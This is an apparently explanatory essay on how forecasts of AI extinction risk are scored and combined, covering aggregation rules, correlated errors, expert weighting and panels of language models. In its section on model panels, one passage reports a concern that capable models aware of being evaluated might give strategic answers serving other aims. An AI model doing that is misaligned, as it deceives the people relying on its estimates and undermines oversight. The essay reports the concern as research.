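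Projection could also explain why the most accurate experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates. People who project their own views predict a median best when their estimates are close to it, so selecting the best predictors also selects people who agree with one another. Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high ones for the others and could have made the same mistake about each, so the pattern across different risks is weaker evidence than it seems.

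Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the skill on unrelated questions, such as how much carbon dioxide other participants expected machines to capture. If people who predicted those forecasts well also gave low estimates of extinction, projecting their views on extinction couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also compare people who gave the same estimate of extinction from AI but differed in how well they predicted others' forecasts. If the better predictors also did better on questions with known answers, intersubjective accuracy would provide information that their own estimates did not.

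### Does predicting people go with predicting events?

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the original superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed 515 participants who had worked alone on questions that typically stayed open for about three months. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and tested how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They also tested personal traits. In the table, a higher correlation means the measure predicted accuracy better.

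| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| The same, using only first forecasts | 0.52 |
| Tests of reasoning and numerical ability | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |

Closeness to the crowd was a much better sign of accuracy than intelligence or knowledge, and an organizer could calculate it before any question had an answer. In a smaller study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, 175 people forecast 11 events, and the correlation between closeness and accuracy across different questions was about 0.43. In that study, closeness was slightly better at distinguishing among poor forecasters than among good ones.

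These studies measured whether people agreed with the crowd, whereas the XPT measured whether they could predict it. A dissenter who knew exactly what everyone else thought would score badly on agreement but very well on the XPT's measure. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 proposal that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy were highly correlated, "at least in the short run." They called intersubjective measures a silver standard, with actual outcomes as the gold standard, and would trust them only where they reduced noise or bias or helped predict real events.

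Agreement with the crowd is a good sign of skill only when the crowd is roughly right. It often is on short-range political questions, because different people's errors tend to cancel out. In an example from Atanasov and Himmelstein, nineteen forecasters rely on the same information and give the same answer, while a twentieth, equally skilled, gives a very different one. The twentieth may know something the others don't, but would rank last on closeness to the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe an alternative measure, which is how much the group's combined forecast improves when it includes a particular person. It requires known outcomes, so it can't identify useful dissenters on questions about extinction.

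In the XPT, participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of extinction, but participants who predicted events well did not. That could mean the two skills differ, though 38 related questions may have been too few to show a connection. If ability to predict events had a correlation of 0.6 with ability to predict people, and predicting people had a correlation of 0.4 with giving low estimates, the expected correlation between predicting events and giving low estimates would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, assuming nothing else linked them. The noise in the XPT's accuracy scores could easily have hidden a correlation of that size.

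The Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether intersubjective accuracy is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The questions due in 2030 will test this over eight years. The XPT questions about AI that have already been answered allow a more demanding test, because both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. Participants who predicted the consensus accurately on those questions could still have been wrong about AI. If they nevertheless forecast AI's progress better than other participants, their low estimates of extinction risk would deserve more weight. Otherwise, their skill at predicting their peers would be a poor reason to trust them about a catastrophe that the consensus might also have misjudged.

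## Which ways of combining estimates reduce the effect of shared values?

Even when forecasters report exactly what they believe, someone usually has to combine their estimates into one number. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 20% and 50%. The organizer invites three more people from the same community as the two who gave the highest estimates, and all three say 20%. The table shows the combined estimate under four common rules.

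| Rule | Original five | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Median | 1% | 20% |

For the original panel, the choice of rule changes the combined estimate by a factor of 14, while the three invitations change the median by a factor of 20. A few extreme estimates usually have little effect on the median, but here nobody's estimate lies between 1% and 20%, so the median moves from one group's range to the other's when the majority changes.

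Real panels can differ by as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a slightly reworded question from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, and using the mean instead raises their figure only to 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, however, and answered more than two years after the researchers. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may affect its accuracy more than the method of combining their answers.

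### The case for each rule

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for cases when one expert is right and nobody knows which. If each of the five panelists is equally likely to be that expert, the chance of extinction is 14.3%. A cost-benefit calculation would then need the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The drawback is that high estimates largely determine the mean. If the most skeptical panelist said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would hardly change.

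The geometric mean of odds gives low estimates more influence. To calculate it, convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* odds together and take the *n*th root. For the original panel this gives

(0.001 × 0.005 × 0.010 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.026

which is a probability of 2.6%. If every panelist learned something that doubled their odds, the combined odds would double too, as they should. But one extreme skeptic has great power under this rule. Saying one in a billion instead of 0.1% would cut the combined estimate from 2.6% to 0.17%. The results also may not add up. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Every outcome then gets 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

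Trimming drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging, and the median is its most extreme form. Both rules make sense if extreme answers are usually mistakes. In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. In another reply, ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says one in ten. The numbers are identical in both examples, so only outside knowledge can show whether to discard the outlier, and this is also true of the panelist who said 50%.

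On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has done well. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), it beat both the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean had an average Brier penalty of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Without that weighting, the three penalties rise to between 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

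These results are weak evidence about how to combine estimates of extinction risk. The Metaculus forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, and the rules differ most when some estimates are far below 1%. Extreme forecasts on ordinary questions also often come from people who have seen later evidence, which is a good reason to give those forecasts more influence. That reason doesn't apply to a one-in-a-billion estimate of extinction, because the person who gives it has not seen later evidence than anyone else.

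### Pushing the combined estimate further

Extremizing means moving a combined estimate away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. Random errors pull an average toward the middle, because someone who believes the probability is 2% has much more room to err upward than downward. Forecasters also hedge because each knows only part of the evidence, even when the group knows enough to be confident. If five people start at 50%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 60%, someone with all their evidence would say 88%.

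In the geopolitical data, an extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate rule. On the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 lowered the Brier penalty slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but raised the logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386, probably because it made some wrong forecasts much more confident. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have partly different information.

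Many people who estimate extinction risk share much of their information because they have read the same few books and earlier estimates. If the five people who said 60% had all read the same report, their combined evidence would still justify only 60%. If the three newcomers on the example panel got their 20% from the member who already said 20%, their agreement adds no evidence to justify a more confident answer.

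Extremizing also needs a starting point to push away from, and 50% is often the wrong one. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, but extremizing away from 50% would lower it. The table shows how the original panel's 2.6% changes if an analyst squares the ratio of its odds to the starting point's odds.

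| Starting point | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 41% |

Extremizing an estimate means moving it further from a starting point. Weather records provide that starting point for rain, but for extinction within ten years, Laplace's rule gave values from 0.003% to 67%. An analyst who extremizes an estimate of extinction therefore mostly determines the result by choosing the starting point.

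### A hundred people who think alike

Averaging lets different people's errors cancel, but they cancel less if people tend to make the same errors. As with related questions in a track record, if any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges are worth about 3.3, and so are 1,000, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. Recruiting from more than one community would be better than adding judges from the same one. If 50 judges came from each of two communities whose errors were unrelated, the same 100 people would be worth about 6.4.

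Even this is too optimistic when everyone leans the same way. Let *b* be the average error that all the judges share, and *σ* the typical size of their remaining errors. The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Adding judges reduces only the errors that vary from judge to judge. If dread has raised everyone's estimate, a larger panel's average will be more stable but just as inflated.

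The next table shows how this would affect the example panel, assuming that some of its five members have multiplied or divided their odds by ten, perhaps because they treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other. Each row gives the combined estimates the panel would have produced without that adjustment.

| Who adjusted their odds | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
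| Nobody | 14.3% | 2.6% | 1% |
| The two highest, upward | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Everyone, upward | 2.3% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| The three lowest, downward | 17% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

The published median is 1% in every case. It is correct if only the two worried members exaggerated, because their estimates would be above the median even without the exaggeration. It is ten times too high if all five members exaggerated, and about nine times too low if the three skeptics understated the danger. So the median protects against a biased minority but not a biased majority, and a reader can't tell from the five published numbers which case applies.

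### Methods that aim at bias

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests combining forecasts in two steps, first removing any bias and then pooling the corrected forecasts. Bias is difficult to measure, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) measured it in geopolitical tournaments with the model they introduced in *Bias, Information, Noise*. In their model, bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, information is how closely a person's judgments follow whatever makes events happen, and noise is variation unrelated to the events. Training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy, and less noise was an important reason in each case.

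The same team reported in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information. But Satopää and his coauthors could separate bias from noise only by comparing forecasts with many outcomes, which nobody can do for extinction. For example, if forecasters give 200 events an average probability of 15% and 20 of them happen, the forecasts are five percentage points too high on average.

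Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate for quantities that the analyst knows or will soon know. The true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time, above the high estimate 5% of the time, and equally often on either side of the middle estimate the rest of the time. Cooke scores an expert's calibration by the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. He multiplies this by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and can give the worst-calibrated experts no weight.

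Suppose two experts answer ten test questions with equally narrow ranges. For Dana, no true values fall below the low figure, five fall between the low and middle figures, four between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. For Eli, who tends to overestimate, the counts are four, four, two and none. Dana's calibration score is about 0.68 and Eli's is about 0.006, so Dana gets more than 100 times as much weight. Unlike averaging, this method can penalize everyone on a panel that leans the same way, if they also lean that way on the test.

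When forecasts of extinction are weighted by accuracy, the result could depend on which questions are used to measure it. In the XPT, weights based on questions about AI benchmarks would have favored the experts, while weights based on questions about carbon capture would have favored the superforecasters. Using all the resolved questions might change the combined estimate little, because accuracy on them was unrelated to views on extinction. Performance weights don't always matter much in other fields either. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) revisited a 2019 study that used Cooke's method to combine 22 specialists' forecasts of how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the 120 millimeters that equal weights gave.

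In Prelec's surprisingly popular method, which needs no test questions, people give an answer and predict how many others will give it. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a group wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group predicts on average that 78% will say so. Then 35% say "no", compared with a predicted 22%, so the method selects "no". It works here because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong.

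That reasoning requires that some people have been able to check the truth, and nobody has been able to check the chance of extinction. If worried people overestimate how worried others are, as the strongest proponents of AI risk did in the XPT, it may simply be because they have spent their time with one another. Suppose the example panel must say whether the chance is above 10%. The worried members predict that 70% will say yes, and the skeptics predict 30%. In the original panel, the average prediction is 46% and only 40% say yes, so the method picks "no." If the three newcomers join and people's predictions stay the same, the average prediction is 55% and 62.5% say yes, so the change in membership alone switches the method's answer to "yes."

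Weighting people by how well they predict others' forecasts has a similar problem. People who project their own views onto others predict best when they are close to the median, so the weights would favor the majority, which is the three skeptics in the original panel and the four people who said 20% in the enlarged one.

An organizer can give each group equal weight so that inviting more people from one group doesn't increase its influence. Combining odds within the skeptical and worried camps, and then between them, gives 4.1% for the original panel and 3.4% for the enlarged one. The estimate falls because the newcomers are less worried than the panelist who said 50%. But the result depends on how the organizer defines the groups. If the organizer divided the five worried members into safety researchers and effective altruists, and both groups had the same average, the combined estimate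 would rise from 3.4% to 6.9%. Equal weighting also doesn't take into account which group is more likely to be right.

No published study appears to have tested how well any of these methods corrects the errors that forecasters' values cause in estimates of rare events. The evidence for the methods comes from subjects such as geopolitics, ice sheets and general knowledge, where people could eventually check the answers or where few participants felt morally obliged to give a particular one.

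### Panels of language models

Language models have no careers to protect, and researchers can question hundreds of them in a day. Models may also be less likely to slant their reasoning toward a preferred conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models and found that the models did not appear to reason as the human participants had, at least when they weren't told to play a particular person. But even a model with no motives can repeat beliefs from its training text that people formed through motivated reasoning.

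In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models Grace and colleagues' general survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. None of the example panel's five estimates would fall within the models' range. Someone who asked several models could easily conclude that informed opinion had settled on 10%, even though the people whose opinions the models learned from still disagree widely.

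Kauk doubts that these were independent judgments. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Loss of control was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and 10% is the AI researchers' median for extinction through loss of control. If worried people write most of the text about AI and extinction, the models' answers will overrepresent their views, much as a panel of volunteers does. Developers' later training may also change the answers. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which could reflect better judgment, different training or both.

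Some evidence suggests that models copy human forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from different companies on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, 241 models would be worth about 1.3. The models' errors varied by subject in much the same way as human forecasters' errors had before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but this comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

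Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. The measure can also be high without any shared bias. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount on every question. Other studies do support the general finding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

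Adding a different model therefore helps more than asking the same one again. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The paper kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, so its results can't show how to combine estimates of a 0.1% risk.

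Some researchers try to create variety by telling one model to play different experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a simulated Delphi panel of 50 "experts" with 40 different roles, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that this adds little variety. In their simulated panels on AI-assisted ransomware, different characters played by the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same character played by different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the panelists read a summary of one another's views, the gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

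Simulated panels can still match the average human expert quite well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the simulated panels' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but varied less between panelists. Lorenz and Fritz found close agreement near known baselines and larger differences further from them. For sea-level rise by 2050 with high warming, two models gave medians of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure. Extinction by 2100 is much further from any known baseline. If the human average is biased, a simulated panel that matches it has the same bias.

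The narrow spread can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) advises researchers to report how much simulated answers vary within each important subgroup, and to give less weight to simulated samples that are more uniform than human ones. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that, for AI risk, the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. They worry that more capable models, aware that they are being evaluated, might give strategic answers that serve some other aim. Asking more copies of the same model would not correct this.

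### Keeping the groups apart

Organizers can also report how the estimates are spread instead of combining them into a single number. In the original panel, three people said between 0.1% and 1%, and two said 20% and 50%. The geometric mean of 2.6% doesn't show this disagreement, and it would be the same if all five people had said 2.6%. If readers can see that the panel is divided, it would make sense for them to ask what its members disagree about.

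Reporting each group's estimate separately also lets readers choose their own weights. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Combining the odds of these medians gives about 1.1% if the two groups count equally and 0.6% if each person does. Readers who have both medians can calculate either figure, or disregard a group they suspect of bias. They couldn't work out the experts' median from the 0.6% alone, or tell that this figure depends on how many superforecasters took part.

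Keeping the camps' estimates separate also makes new evidence easier to use. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to the example panel's two camps, the skeptics, who average 0.5%, and the worried members, who average 35%. The reader's overall estimate is then 17.8%. Now suppose a warning sign appears that is four times as likely if the worried camp understands AI correctly than if the skeptics do. The reader should raise that camp's weight to 80%, which raises the estimate to about 28%. If the sign were instead four times as likely on the skeptics' view, the estimate would fall to about 7%. A reader who had only the 17.8% figure could not make either calculation.

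Jackson and colleagues argue that disagreement among risk models with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter most, and that models with very different totals may still rank the possible precautions in the same order. Researchers can compare groups of people in the same way. Separate figures for each group let readers pick the group whose answer they already liked, but others can see which group they picked.
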